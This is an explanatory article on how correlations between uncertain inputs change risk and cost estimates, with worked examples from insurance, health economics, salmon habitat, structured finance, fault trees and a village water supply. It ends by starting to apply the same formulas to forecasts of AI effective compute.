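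Ferson and colleagues recommend starting from the widest limits and narrowing them as evidence comes in, instead of starting from independence. Iskandar also favours calculating bounds. But the worst case can be unrealistic. Reaching 24% requires A and B to be negatively related among their highest values, in a pattern specific to this threshold, which few real causes would produce. The limits are most useful when even the worst case is acceptable, because the analyst then doesn't need to estimate the dependence. When the worst case isn't acceptable, comparing a few copulas that correspond to plausible causes is usually more informative.

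### When independence makes extremes more likely

Averaging independent inputs normally makes extreme results rarer, but it makes them more common when the inputs have heavy enough tails. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is x^(−α) for any x above 1, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average never converges as the number of draws grows, because rare, enormous values keep raising it.

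Averaging n independent losses gives n chances of a huge loss, but a single loss has to exceed nx to push the average above x on its own. If the chance that a single loss exceeds a high threshold x is about x^(−α), the chance that the average does is about n × (nx)^(−α), which is n^(1−α) times as large. With ten losses, averaging therefore makes an extreme result ten times less likely if α = 2, but about 3.2 times more likely if α = 0.5.

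Under perfect positive dependence, identically distributed losses are all equal, so their average has the same distribution as one of them. The comparison with a single loss is therefore also a comparison between independence and perfect positive dependence. For two losses with α = 1, the chance that the average exceeds x can be worked out exactly:

P(average > x) = 1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²)

The 1/x term is the chance that a single loss exceeds x, and the other term is positive for every x above 1. The chance of an average above 2 is 64% if the losses are independent and 50% if they are perfectly dependent. For an average above 10, the chances are 11.5% and 10%.

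Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that the increase can hold at every threshold and not just at high ones. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The losses all have the same distribution, and it is "super-Pareto", which means that one can obtain it by applying an increasing, convex and non-constant function to a Pareto quantity with α = 1. All Pareto distributions with α ≤ 1 qualify, and every super-Pareto distribution has an infinite mean.
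- The losses are independent or "weakly negatively associated". The latter means that learning that one loss is below some level never makes it more likely that the others are jointly small.
- The weights in the average are not negative and add up to 1.

The weighted average is then at least as likely as a single loss to exceed any given threshold. If two or more weights are positive, it is more likely to exceed any threshold that a single loss might, but is not certain to, exceed. Every percentile of the average is therefore at least as high as the same percentile of a single loss, including those that banks and insurers use to set their capital.

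Catastrophes such as earthquakes usually cause no loss in a given year, so Chen and colleagues also cover losses that occur only after a triggering event. The triggers can depend on one another in any way, as long as they are independent of the loss sizes. The single loss in this comparison has a trigger probability equal to the weighted average of the other losses' trigger probabilities. This version also requires the convex function that defines the distribution to be zero at 0 and positive at 1, as it is for every Pareto distribution with α ≤ 1.

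The infinite mean is essential. Chen and colleagues prove that if identically distributed losses have a finite mean and aren't always equal, their average must be less likely than a single loss to exceed some threshold, whatever the dependence between them. For positive losses, this is because the mean equals the total area under the curve of exceedance probabilities. Averaging doesn't change a finite mean, so an increase in probability at some thresholds has to come with a decrease at others.

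Vincent (2025) shows in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* that spreading exposure across positive independent losses always raises the chance of exceeding small enough thresholds. If the mean is finite, the spread-out portfolio still varies less around the same mean, so a risk-averse person would prefer it. In the infinite-mean cases that meet Vincent's conditions, spreading exposure raises the chance of exceeding every threshold. The independent losses can also have different distributions, in which case the portfolio is compared with a single loss chosen at random, with probabilities equal to the portfolio weights.

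This effect helps the investor when the quantities are profits, such as those from research projects with a small chance of an enormous payoff. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that spreading investment more evenly over independent, infinite-mean Pareto profits raises the chance that the combined profit exceeds any given threshold, so an investor doesn't have to be risk-averse to prefer it.

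Vincent lists nuclear accidents, cyber losses and deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics among the risks that researchers have modelled with infinite-mean Pareto distributions. Real losses are limited, and any cap makes the mean finite. But if each of n losses is capped at c, the cap doesn't change the chance that their equally weighted average exceeds a threshold below c/n, because one loss at the cap is enough to exceed it. With ten insurers sharing losses capped at $100 billion each, the reversal would still hold for average losses up to $10 billion. A lognormal distribution has a finite mean however wide it is, so the theorem never applies to a model with only lognormal inputs.

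## How large the effect has been in published studies

Published estimates of the effect range from negligible to large enough to reverse a decision. In 1992, Smith and colleagues looked for rules of thumb for when health risk analysts could skip estimating correlations. In 1995, Bukowski and colleagues concluded from tests on pairs of inputs that the choice of input distributions probably affects the result more than whether correlations are included. But *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) warned that Monte Carlo simulation can give overly optimistic results when the analyst has no information about correlations.

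### Testing the rules of thumb

Bukowski and colleagues' conclusion is easy to reproduce for two inputs. Suppose an analyst adds two inputs and knows only their ranges, which are equally wide. A flat distribution has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of a symmetric triangular one over the same range, so switching both inputs from triangular to flat widens the total by 41%. Going from independence to perfect positive dependence also widens it by 41%, while a correlation of 0.5 widens it by only 22%.

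Switching the distribution shape widens the total by 41% regardless of the number of inputs, n, but the width ratio for correlation, √(1 + (n − 1)ρ), grows with n. At ρ = 0.2, correlation has the larger effect once there are more than six inputs.

Bukowski and colleagues also cite earlier studies which found that correlation has little effect on the main part of the distribution unless the correlation and the variances are both large. This holds for two inputs but can fail with more. For two lognormal factors that are each uncertain by about 10%, a correlation of 0.2 in logs raises the 95th percentile of the product by 2%. For ten such factors with the same correlation, the 95th percentile rises by 42% and the 75th by 15%.

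A third rule uses a cut-off. Wu and Tsang (2004), in *Second-order Monte Carlo uncertainty/variability analysis using correlated model parameters*, cite several earlier papers, including those by Smith and colleagues and Bukowski and colleagues, for the view that including correlations is especially important when they exceed 0.7. For the sum of two equally uncertain inputs, assuming independence when ρ is 0.7 makes the standard deviation 23% too small. Much weaker correlations cause the same error in larger models:

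| Number of equally uncertain inputs | Common correlation that makes independence 10% too narrow | Common correlation that makes it 23% too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 30 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

The cut-off also does not account for signs or relative spreads. For the difference between two equally uncertain inputs, assuming independence when ρ is 0.7 makes the standard deviation 83% too large. If one input is five times as uncertain as the other, the same correlation increases the standard deviation of their sum by only 13%. *Covering Unknown Correlations in Bayesian Priors by Inflating Uncertainties* (2025) similarly finds that the importance of an assumed correlation depends on the relative sizes of the uncertainties. No single cut-off for ρ can therefore work for every model, but an analyst with rough standard deviations can use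 the variance formula to estimate how much a plausible correlation would matter.

In *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation*, Henke (2021) states, without testing it, that the error in a cost estimate from inaccurate correlations generally grows with distance from the 50% confidence level. This is exactly right for a normally distributed total, because each percentile is the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations. An error in the standard deviation therefore leaves the 50th percentile unchanged but shifts the 95th by 1.64 times the error and the 99th by 2.33 times. Two analysts running the same model could disagree about whether correlation matters because one reports the median and the other the 99th percentile.

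The rule fails in the far tail if the inputs are bounded. In the building project, the totals under independence and perfect positive dependence differ most near the 90th percentile, by 3.6 weeks. The gap falls to 1.9 weeks at the 99th percentile and to zero at the longest possible total.

It can also fail if correlation moves the median. When two steps run at the same time, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the median delay of whichever finishes later by 0.15 weeks, but lowers the 95th percentile by only 0.03 weeks.

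### Errors in both directions

Life cycle assessment estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. Groen and Heijungs report that most such studies ignore correlations, even when they include an uncertainty analysis. In an artificial case study of electricity production, they found that an analytical approach and random sampling gave approximately the same output variance. The two methods also gave similar sensitivity indices, which measure how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. An analyst can therefore sometimes calculate in advance the size and direction of the error from ignoring correlations. Groen and Heijungs add that in some cases ignoring correlation has a minimal effect on decision-making tools.

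*Neglecting correlations leads to misestimated model errors in EFT predictions* (2026) gives an example from physics in which assuming independence makes the result too wide. Physicists often approximate a quantity with the first few terms of a series and fit the coefficients to data. The fit partly compensates for the missing terms, so errors in the coefficients tend to cancel errors from leaving out those terms. In a simple case, treating the two errors as independent overstated the uncertainty by up to a factor of two. If the two errors were equally large, a correlation of −0.75 between them would produce that factor of two.

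### When the direction changes within one model

Wu and Tsang's model estimates the percentage of salmon embryos that survive as fine sand settles in the gravel around them. The sand slows the flow of water that brings oxygen and removes waste. The three uncertain inputs are the size of the sand grains relative to the gravel, the pressure that drives the water, and the length of the water's path through the gravel. Wu and Tsang gave each a triangular distribution and took correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 from 13 sets of experimental data.

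Independent draws and draws with correlations of 0.8 and 0.9 gave nearly the same median and 95th percentile for survival at every level of sand, but different 5th percentiles. When sand made up less than about 20% of the volume, independent draws made the 5th percentile too low and the 90% interval too wide. Above that level, they made the 5th percentile too high and the interval too narrow.

The sign rule explains the reversal. In clean gravel, higher pressure speeds up the water and a longer path slows it down, so a positive correlation between them narrows the range of speeds. Once sand has filled the pores, path length matters much less. Higher pressure and coarser sand both speed up the flow, so their positive correlation widens the range. Applying the first-order formula to Wu and Tsang's equations gives a width ratio for water speed of about 0.5 in clean gravel and 1.25 in gravel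 full of sand. The 95th percentile of survival probably changes little because their fitted survival curve peaks at 91%, so the best outcomes can't vary much.

Correlation widened another output of the same model, the drop in survival between clean and sand-filled gravel, under all four methods of generating correlated draws. The standard deviation was 9.4 percentage points with independent draws and between 12.7 and 14.2 with correlated ones, depending on the method. The methods produced visibly different scatter plots but similar results. Haas had found that the choice of method could matter substantially, so this agreement may not carry over to other models.

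### Choosing a medical treatment

*Handling Input Correlations in Pharmacoeconomic Models* (Naveršnik and Rojnik, 2012) added correlations between inputs to health economics examples from published studies. In most cases the best decision stayed the same, but the value of gathering further information changed significantly. The results depended mainly on the strength of the correlation and were similar for different dependence structures.

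Correlation can change the value of information without changing the decision. Suppose the advantage of one treatment over another is normally distributed, with a mean of $15 million and a standard deviation of $10 million. The first treatment then has a 93% probability of being the better choice. If correlation doubles the standard deviation, this probability falls to 77%, so the decision stays the same. But the expected value of perfect information, which is the most it would be worth paying to learn the truth before choosing, rises from $0.3 million to $2.6 million.

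Neine and Curran (2020), in *An Algorithm to Generate Correlated Input-Parameters to Be Used in Probabilistic Sensitivity Analyses*, measured the effect on an upper percentile. They used a cost-effectiveness model for shingles in which the incidence of the disease depends on age, and ran 5,000 simulations. The table gives the cost per QALY that 90% of the simulations stayed below:

| Correlation between inputs | Only incidence uncertain | Most inputs uncertain |
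|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25,000 | $38,000 |
| 0.5 | $33,000 | $48,000 |
| 0.9 | $38,000 | $58,000 |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 increases the 90th percentile by about half in both versions. If a health service were willing to pay up to $40,000 per QALY and required 90% of simulated results to fall within that limit, the version with most inputs uncertain would pass with independent inputs but fail at a correlation of 0.5.

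*Investigating Input Correlation in Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* (Taylor, Fewster and colleagues, 2024) compared a hypothetical treatment with an alternative, using a model in which patients move between health states. The model was run with no correlation, with correlation only within each type of input (such as costs), and with correlation between all inputs. The central estimate of cost per QALY hardly changed, but the probability that the treatment was cost-effective ranged from 61% to 93%. The result was always most certain with no correlation and least certain with correlation between all inputs. This difference grew with the number of health states, and therefore of inputs, as the variance formula predicts.

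*PSA Correlation*, the University of York's interactive version of the model, describes the fully correlated version as a worst case. One random multiplier determines every input, and a high value makes all of them worsen the treatment's cost-effectiveness. If the treatment's net benefit is roughly normal and its mean stays the same, a fall from 93% to 61% implies that its distribution becomes about 5.3 times as wide. Perfect positive dependence among 28 equally important inputs would widen it that much, but a moderate correlation would require many more inputs.

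Barker, Fewster and colleagues, in *Economic Evaluation Results Are Substantially Affected by Parameter Input Correlation*, report the same pattern, and find that the effect depends on how close the cost per QALY is to the limit the health service will pay. Taylor and colleagues found it largest when the cost was moderately close to the limit. A normal distribution shows why. A treatment exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of being cost-effective however wide the distribution is. If the mean is 1.5 standard deviations on the favourable side of the limit, doubling the width lowers the chance from 93% to 77%. At four standard deviations, doubling the width lowers it from almost 100% to 98%.

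Widening the results can move a probability toward 50% but not past it, as long as the median stays the same. *Variable Correlation Substantially Influences Uncertainty and Value of Information Estimation* (Groeneveld, Glick and Schwartz, 2004) reports a case where the preferred treatment changed. It compares two hypothetical treatments, A and B, each with an annual cost and an annual risk of death, at a limit of $100,000 per QALY.

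| Assumed correlation | Probability that B is the better choice | Value of perfect information per patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | $10,353 |
| High between A's costs and benefits | 4% | $2,075 |
| High within and between both treatments | 36% | $18,063 |

Correlation must therefore have changed the middle of the distribution as well as its width. This is probably because a patient's total cost is roughly the annual cost times the number of years the patient survives, and correlation between two inputs changes the mean of their product. For models that multiply correlated inputs, it is not safe to rely on Naveršnik and Rojnik's finding that the best decision usually stays the same.

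### The herd inspection model

Iskandar's herd model is about deciding how many animals to test. Testing costs money, an undetected infection can cause an expensive outbreak, and a detected one means destroying the herd. The test's sensitivity and specificity have precise distributions with means of 85% and 90%. For the other two inputs, Iskandar specifies only a range and a median or mean. The infection probability is between 0.0002 and 0.0032 with a median of 0.0016, and the outbreak cost is between 5 and 20 million with a mean of 10 million. He then calculates limits that cover every distribution consistent with those values.

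The eleven scenarios combine three assumptions about dependence. "Specified" means a Gaussian copula, and "unknown" means the calculation searches for the worst and best possible joint distributions. The table gives the upper limits on the median loss and on the probability of a loss above 3 million. The lower limits are the same in every scenario, at 0.308 million for the median loss and zero for the probability.

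| Infection probability and outbreak cost | Sensitivity and specificity | Between the two pairs | Highest median loss (millions) | Highest chance of losing over 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | None | 2.912 | 47.7% |
| Specified | Independent | None | 2.856 | 46.4% |
| Unknown | Independent | None | 3.024 | 50.2% |
| Independent | Specified | None | 2.912 | 47.5% |
| Independent | Unknown | None | 2.940 | 47.5% |
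| Specified | Specified | None | 2.884 | 46.3% |
| Specified | Unknown | None | 2.884 | 46.2% |
| Unknown | Specified | None | 3.024 | 50.0% |
| Unknown | Unknown | None | 2.968 | 50.0% |
| Independent | Specified | Unknown | 3.080 | 52.5% |
| Specified | Specified | Specified | 2.912 | 47.7% |

Dependence changes the limits only slightly compared with the rest of the uncertainty, although Iskandar concludes that the effect was material. The upper limit on the median is at most 2% lower or 6% higher than under full independence. Even under independence, the median could be anywhere from 0.308 to 2.912 million, a ninefold range that comes mostly from not knowing the marginal distributions. In this model, better data on infection rates and outbreak costs would probably narrow the result more than better data on dependence.

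Some of the differences are probably numerical error. Every median in the table is a multiple of 0.028 million, so the calculation probably used a grid with steps of that size. Allowing unknown dependence cannot lower an upper limit, because it includes all the other possibilities. Yet the highest median is 0.056 million lower when the dependence is unknown for both pairs than when it is unknown only for infection probability and outbreak cost. This discrepancy is as large as the biggest reduction from specifying a copula. In the last column, such discrepancies are only about 0.2 percentage points, so the rise from 47.7% to 52.5% is more likely to be real.

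### Checking forecasts against outcomes

All these studies compare one version of a model with another, and none checks the resulting intervals against what later happened. They therefore show how much an assumed correlation changes a forecast, but not which forecast was more accurate. Several of the models are also hypothetical, and researchers who write about correlation have reason to choose examples in which it matters. The average of the published results therefore shouldn't be treated as the typical effect.

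Even a correlation estimated from data may be quite uncertain. If Wu and Tsang's 13 data sets are independent and roughly normal, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.94.

Testing the independence assumption directly would take many forecasts. Suppose forecasters assume independence and the true distributions are 1.3 times as wide as the modeled ones. If the outputs are normal, the forecasters' 90% intervals will contain the outcome about 79% of the time. They would need nearly 80 forecasts with known outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting this shortfall at the 5% significance level. The forecast errors would also have to be independent of each other, since one shared surprise could push many outcomes outside their intervals.

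## When assuming independence is conservative and when it is not

An analyst who can't measure a correlation may be willing to assume independence if the resulting error is conservative, meaning it overstates the risk that matters for the decision. An error that understates that risk is anticonservative. Assuming independence can produce either kind of error, depending on who is deciding and what would harm them.

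In the pipeline model, three uncertain factors multiply to give a cleanup cost with a median of $10 million. Suppose each pair of factors has a true correlation of 0.5 in logs, but the analyst assumes independence. The error affects three companies differently:

| Company | Harmful result | Chance if independent | Chance at ρ = 0.5 | Assuming independence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline owner with $100 million | Cost above $100 million | 12% | 21% | Anticonservative |
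| Pipeline owner with $1 million | Cost above $1 million | 88% | 79% | Conservative |
| Contractor who needs $1 million of work | Cost below $1 million | 12% | 21% | Anticonservative |

The cost is lognormal, so the chance that it exceeds a threshold t is

P(cost > t) = 1 − Φ(log(t/m)/s)

where m is the median, s is the log standard deviation in the same base, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal quantity is below z. Correlation changes only s. A larger s brings the fraction closer to zero and the chance closer to 50%. That raises the chance if the threshold is above the median and lowers it if the threshold is below. At the median itself, correlation makes no difference.

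Some decisions depend on the size of a loss as well as its probability. If the government covers whatever the owner with $1 million can't pay, its expected bill is $72 million when the factors are independent and $532 million at ρ = 0.5. Assuming independence overstates the chance that the government has to pay anything, but understates its expected bill by a factor of about seven.

*Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* defines "conservative" more strictly. The estimated risk must not be systematically lower than the actual risk, and the uncertainty around it must not be narrower than the data justify. For the owner with $1 million, assuming independence doesn't understate the risk of bankruptcy, but it fails the second condition because its 90% interval for the cost spans 2.8 orders of magnitude instead of 4.0.

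### Sums, products, differences and quotients

The next table shows the direction of the error from assuming independence when high results are harmful. It applies to sums and differences of jointly normal inputs, and to products and quotients of jointly lognormal inputs.

| Output | True dependence | Chance of exceeding a threshold above the median | Chance of exceeding a threshold below the median | Mean |
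|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Positive | Anticonservative | Conservative | No error |
| Sum | Negative | Conservative | Anticonservative | No error |
| Product | Positive | Anticonservative | Conservative | Anticonservative |
| Product | Negative | Conservative | Anticonservative | Conservative |
| Difference | Positive | Conservative | Anticonservative | No error |
| Difference | Negative | Anticonservative | Conservative | No error |
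| Quotient | Positive | Conservative | Anticonservative | Conservative |
| Quotient | Negative | Anticonservative | Conservative | Anticonservative |

"Conservative" and "anticonservative" swap in every cell if low results are the harmful ones, as with crop yields, or with arrival dates for someone preparing for advanced AI. In a model with many inputs, the direction depends on whether the covariance terms sum to a positive or negative number.

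Inputs that share a cause often rise and fall together, so analysts will need the rows for positive dependence most often. For such inputs, assuming independence understates the chance of a very high sum or product but overstates the chance of a very high difference or quotient. For example, when an analyst estimates water intake per kilogram of body weight, ignoring the correlation between intake and weight makes the highest results look higher than they are, which errs toward protecting people.

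The table may not hold for other distributions. With the infinite-mean Pareto losses, a high average was more likely under independence than under perfect positive dependence, so assuming independence would have been conservative even at high thresholds.

Smith and colleagues suggested that analysts could ignore small correlations when estimating means. Ferson and colleagues complain that others have applied this advice to the tails, which are usually what a risk analyst cares about. Even for means, the advice works only if the inputs are not too uncertain. In the pipeline model, a correlation of just 0.05 between each pair of factors raises the expected cost by 22%.

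### When the risk is a joint event

Many risk assessments ask whether something happens, such as the failure of a pump, instead of how large a quantity is. Dependence between two events moves the chance that both happen and the chance that at least one happens in opposite directions. If each event has a probability of 10%, the chances are:

| Dependence | Both happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
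| Never together | 0% | 20% |
| Independent | 1% | 19% |
| Perfect positive | 10% | 10% |

The two chances add up to 20% in every row. This is because adding the separate probabilities of two events counts the cases where both happen twice, so that

P(A) + P(B) = P(at least one) + P(both)

whatever the dependence. If failures are positively dependent, assuming independence is therefore conservative for a machine that stops when either of two parts fails. It is anticonservative for a machine with a backup, which stops only when both fail.

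The chance of both events can't exceed the smaller of their probabilities, and the chance of at least one can't be below the larger. The equation above then gives the opposite limits. Ferson and colleagues apply these limits to events with probabilities of 29% and 22%:

| What the analyst assumes | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 6.4% | 44.6% |
| Perfect positive dependence | 22% | 29% |
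| Perfect negative dependence | 0% | 51% |
| Only that the dependence is not negative | 6.4% to 22% | 29% to 44.6% |
| Only that the dependence is not positive | 0% to 6.4% | 44.6% to 51% |
| Nothing | 0% to 22% | 29% to 51% |

Knowing the sign of the dependence is enough to narrow both ranges. For instance, two parts with the same manufacturing and repair history are unlikely to be negatively dependent. If they aren't, independence gives the lowest possible chance that both fail and the highest possible chance that at least one does. Dependence can also be negative, as when one of two safety systems always starts first. That system wears out while the other stays in good condition, so they are less likely to fail together.

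A single number fully describes the dependence between two events with known probabilities, which isn't true for two quantities. That number can be the ordinary correlation, calculated by recording each event as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't. For the events in the table, this correlation has to lie between −0.34 and 0.83, and a value of 0.2 gives a 10.1% chance that both happen. But on another scale, based on the Frank copula, a correlation of 0.2 gives only a 7.0% chance, so the analyst has to say which scale a number is on.

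In a larger system, the effect of dependence varies a great deal from part to part. Ferson and colleagues take the example of a tank that a pump fills with compressed air. A pressure switch stops the pump when the tank is full, and if the switch fails, a timer shuts the system down after 60 seconds. The tank can rupture in three ways:

- The tank itself fails at normal pressure, with a probability of 5 in a million per use.
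- The relay that powers the pump fails, with a probability of 30 in a million.
- The pressure switch fails, with a probability of 100 in a million, and so does at least one of the three parts of the emergency shutdown, which have probabilities of 30, 30 and 100 in a million.

If all the failures are independent, the chance of a rupture is about 35 in a million. With no assumption about dependence, it lies between 30 and about 140 in a million.

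Almost all of the possible increase comes from the backup. Under independence, the pressure switch and the emergency shutdown fail together about 0.016 times in a million uses, which adds almost nothing to the total. But if the switch failed only when the shutdown had failed too, they would fail together 100 times in a million, about 6,000 times as often. Dependence can barely raise the rest of the risk, because the chance that at least one of several rare events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, and independence already gives almost exactly that sum.

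Ferson and colleagues also ran a version in which the pressure switch and the emergency shutdown had a correlation of 0.15 on the Frank scale. They made no assumption about how the relay depended on either one, but the chance of a rupture stayed between 34.99 and 35.04 in a million. The most useful question for the engineers is therefore whether anything could disable the switch and the shutdown at the same time.

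### Two loans and two investors

Correlation can hurt one investor and help another with a claim on the same loans. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives an example of two loans, each with a 10% chance of default. Each loan pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and two investors divide the payments. The first-loss investor bears the first $1 of losses, so gets nothing if either loan defaults. The second-loss investor gets nothing only if both default.

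These are the two joint events from before. Under independence, the first-loss investor has a 19% chance of losing everything and the second-loss investor a 1% chance. Under perfect positive dependence, both have a 10% chance. For values in between, Coval and colleagues define the default correlation as

ρ = (P(both) − p²)/(p(1 − p))

where p is the probability that a loan defaults. With p = 10%, the chance that both default is 1% + 9% × ρ.

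| Default correlation | First-loss investor loses | Second-loss investor loses | Expected loss on both claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% | $0.20 |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 2.8% | $0.20 |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% | $0.20 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | $0.20 |

Assuming independence is therefore conservative for the first-loss investor, but it understates the second-loss investor's risk. For someone who holds both claims, it gives the right expected loss but understates the chance of losing the full $2. The relative error is much larger for the second-loss investor, whose risk nearly triples at a correlation of 0.2, while the first-loss investor's falls by only a tenth.

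Credit rating agencies faced this problem on a large scale before the 2008 financial crisis. They had long rated the bonds of individual companies without needing to know how defaults were related, but to rate claims on a pool of loans, they had to estimate that relation. Coval and colleagues simulated pools of 100 bonds, each rated just below investment grade. Under their baseline assumptions, the most protected claim earned the top rating, AAA, and made up 88% of the pool.

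In 2007, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA ratings it had given to claims on pools of mortgage, credit card and car loan securities. These downgrades don't show how much of the rating error came from correlation, because dividing a pool into claims also magnifies errors in the estimated default and recovery rates.

### The case for independence as a default

The practical argument for assuming independence is that it requires only each input's marginal distribution. A model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs, and an analyst with no data on how any pair is correlated could fairly say that a correlation of 0.3 is as arbitrary as zero.

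A more theoretical argument comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the possible outcomes, and the principle is to choose the most even distribution that fits what one knows. For two inputs,

joint entropy = entropy of X + entropy of Y − mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one input reveals about the other. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the inputs are independent. If the analyst knows only the marginals, assuming independence therefore gives the joint distribution with the highest entropy.

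But choosing the joint distribution with the highest entropy is not necessarily cautious, because a less even distribution can produce a wider output. For the building project's five design times and five construction times, independence makes all 25 combinations equally likely, while perfect positive dependence allows only five. Perfect dependence therefore has lower entropy, but it gives the total a standard deviation of 9.9 weeks, compared with 7.6 under independence.

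Ferson also thinks that analysts who use such principles claim more than they know. He asked risk analysts on a mailing list about the product of two quantities, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5, with no further information. About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied gave the range from 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third recommended a probabilistic method, and most of them described a Monte Carlo simulation with flat distributions.

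With independent draws from those flat distributions, the product exceeds 0.18 only 2.6% of the time. With perfect positive dependence, it does so 11% of the time. The information in the question also allows for a product that is always above 0.18. Ferson accepts that a flat distribution may reasonably represent a single unknown number, but he considers it overconfident in risk analysis, where the aim is to estimate how often something will happen.

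If the analyst doesn't know the sign of a correlation, assuming independence can understate the chance of an extreme sum, even when the possible errors in the variance cancel. Suppose two normal inputs each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. The variance of their sum is then either 3 or 1, which averages to 2, the same as under independence. But the chance that the sum is more than 4.24 above its mean, which is three standard deviations under independence, rises from 0.13% to 0.36%.

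Ferson and colleagues reply that not knowing how inputs depend on each other is no evidence that they are independent, and they call unjustified assumptions of independence wishful thinking. They would calculate limits instead. If the limits are too wide to support a decision, they consider that healthy, because it gives people a reason to collect more data. Iskandar adds that assuming independence can give weight to implausible combinations of inputs.

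This approach can produce limits too wide to help with decisions that can't wait for more data. But Ferson and colleagues agree that independence is clearly justified in many situations, and they allow models that assume it for some pairs of inputs and assume nothing about the dependence between others. Dependence doesn't matter when an input is a fixed number, and if the analyst knows only an input's range, knowing how it depends on another input usually wouldn't narrow the result.

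An analyst can reasonably assume independence for simplicity when a quick calculation shows that no plausible correlation would change the decision. Otherwise, the analyst needs a positive reason to think the inputs are unrelated, such as separate causes and separate data.

### Perfect positive dependence as a cautious default

Perfect positive dependence requires no more data than independence and is just as easy to simulate. Ferson and colleagues think it may be closer to the truth than independence for parts with the same supplier and service history. They also mention that it is used to estimate how long computer programs take to run, since the same settings can slow several parts of a program.

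Perfect positive dependence gives a sum its largest possible variance, so assuming it is cautious for someone who has to pay an uncertain total. For other outputs, it can be much less cautious than assuming independence. Under this assumption, the city choosing between two bridge designs would conclude that the design with the lower expected cost was certain to be cheaper, because the two costs have equal standard deviations and would always rise and fall by the same amount. The true probability was 88%. Similarly, a chain of 20 links that each have a 10% chance of breaking has an 88% chance of breaking if the links are independent, but only a 10% chance if they are perfectly dependent.

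Even for a group of loans, perfect positive dependence isn't always the worst case. If three investors divide three loans in the same way, the middle investor loses everything when at least two loans default. If each loan has a 10% chance of defaulting, the probability of this is 2.8% under independence and 10% under perfect positive dependence. It could be as high as 15% if exactly two loans defaulted whenever any did.

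Coval and colleagues describe a more complicated arrangement that combines the first-loss claims from two separate pairs of loans and divides them into two new claims. The safer new claim fails if at least one loan defaults in each pair. This has a 3.6% chance of happening if all four loans are independent and a 10% chance if all four are perfectly dependent. The chance rises to 19% if the loans within each pair are independent but each one defaults exactly when its counterpart in the other pair does. Applying the same dependence assumption to all the loans would miss this case.

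Where assuming perfect positive dependence is conservative, it may be too conservative. For the total of ten equally uncertain inputs with a true correlation of 0.2, it overstates the standard deviation by a factor of 1.9, while assuming independence understates it by a factor of 1.7. A company that assumes perfect positive dependence when sizing its financial reserve will have less money to spend on preventing the losses.

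### How to check a model

An analyst can often find out whether dependence matters without estimating any correlation precisely. Suppose a village gets its summer water from a spring and a river, and will drill a well if the chance of a shortage is above 5%. The inputs are jointly normal, in thousands of cubic metres:

| Input | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Water from the spring | 80 | 12 |
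| Water from the river | 50 | 9 |
| Demand | 100 | 8 |

1. **Name the decision, the output and the harmful direction.** The decision is whether to drill. The output is the water left over, which is the supply from both sources minus demand and has a mean of 30. The harmful result is anything below zero.
2. **Find the sign of each covariance term.** A dry summer reduces the water from both sources, so their correlation is positive and, by the sign rule, widens the output. Hot, dry weather also raises demand while supply falls. That correlation is negative, but demand lowers the output, so it widens the output too. The threshold of zero is below the mean, so a wider distribution makes a shortage more likely, and assuming independence is anticonservative.
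3. **Run the plausible extremes.** These should be the weakest and strongest correlations that real causes could produce, not automatically −1 and 1. Here the analyst might try 0.1 between the two sources with demand independent of both, and then 0.6 between the sources with −0.4 between demand and each source. If some covariance terms widen the output and others narrow it, one run should combine the strongest widening terms with the weakest narrowing ones, and another should do the reverse. For a decision that depends on very rare results, the analyst should also try a copula with tail dependence.
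4. **Report whether the decision changes.** The report should include the correlation at which it changes, if there is one.

| Assumption | Standard deviation of the water left over | Chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 17.0 | 3.9% |
| Weakest plausible correlations | 17.6 | 4.4% |
| Strongest plausible correlations | 23.5 | 10.1% |

The village would not drill if it assumed independence or the weakest correlations, but it would if it assumed the strongest. If demand is independent of supply, the decision changes when the correlation between the spring and the river reaches about 0.2, so the village can check its records for evidence that the correlation is above or below that value. If it were willing to accept a 15% chance of a shortage, it wouldn't need to check, because it wouldn't drill under any of these assumptions.

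## Effective compute at a future date

Many forecasts of AI progress multiply growth factors, so the log-space formulas for products apply to them directly. They usually start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Algorithms also improve, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) combines the two effects in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an index of how efficiently algorithms use it. In Davidson's example, one operation with the algorithms of 2025 might be worth ten with those of 2020.

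Training compute is itself the money spent on a training run times the number of operations each dollar buys. Therefore

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

If each of the three factors grows at a steady rate, measured in OOM a year, effective compute grows at the sum of their rates. Davidson used this to estimate how long AI would take to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to performing all of them. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to all of them would take 4 OOM of effective compute, though anything from about 1 to 8 seemed plausible.

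### Estimates of the rates

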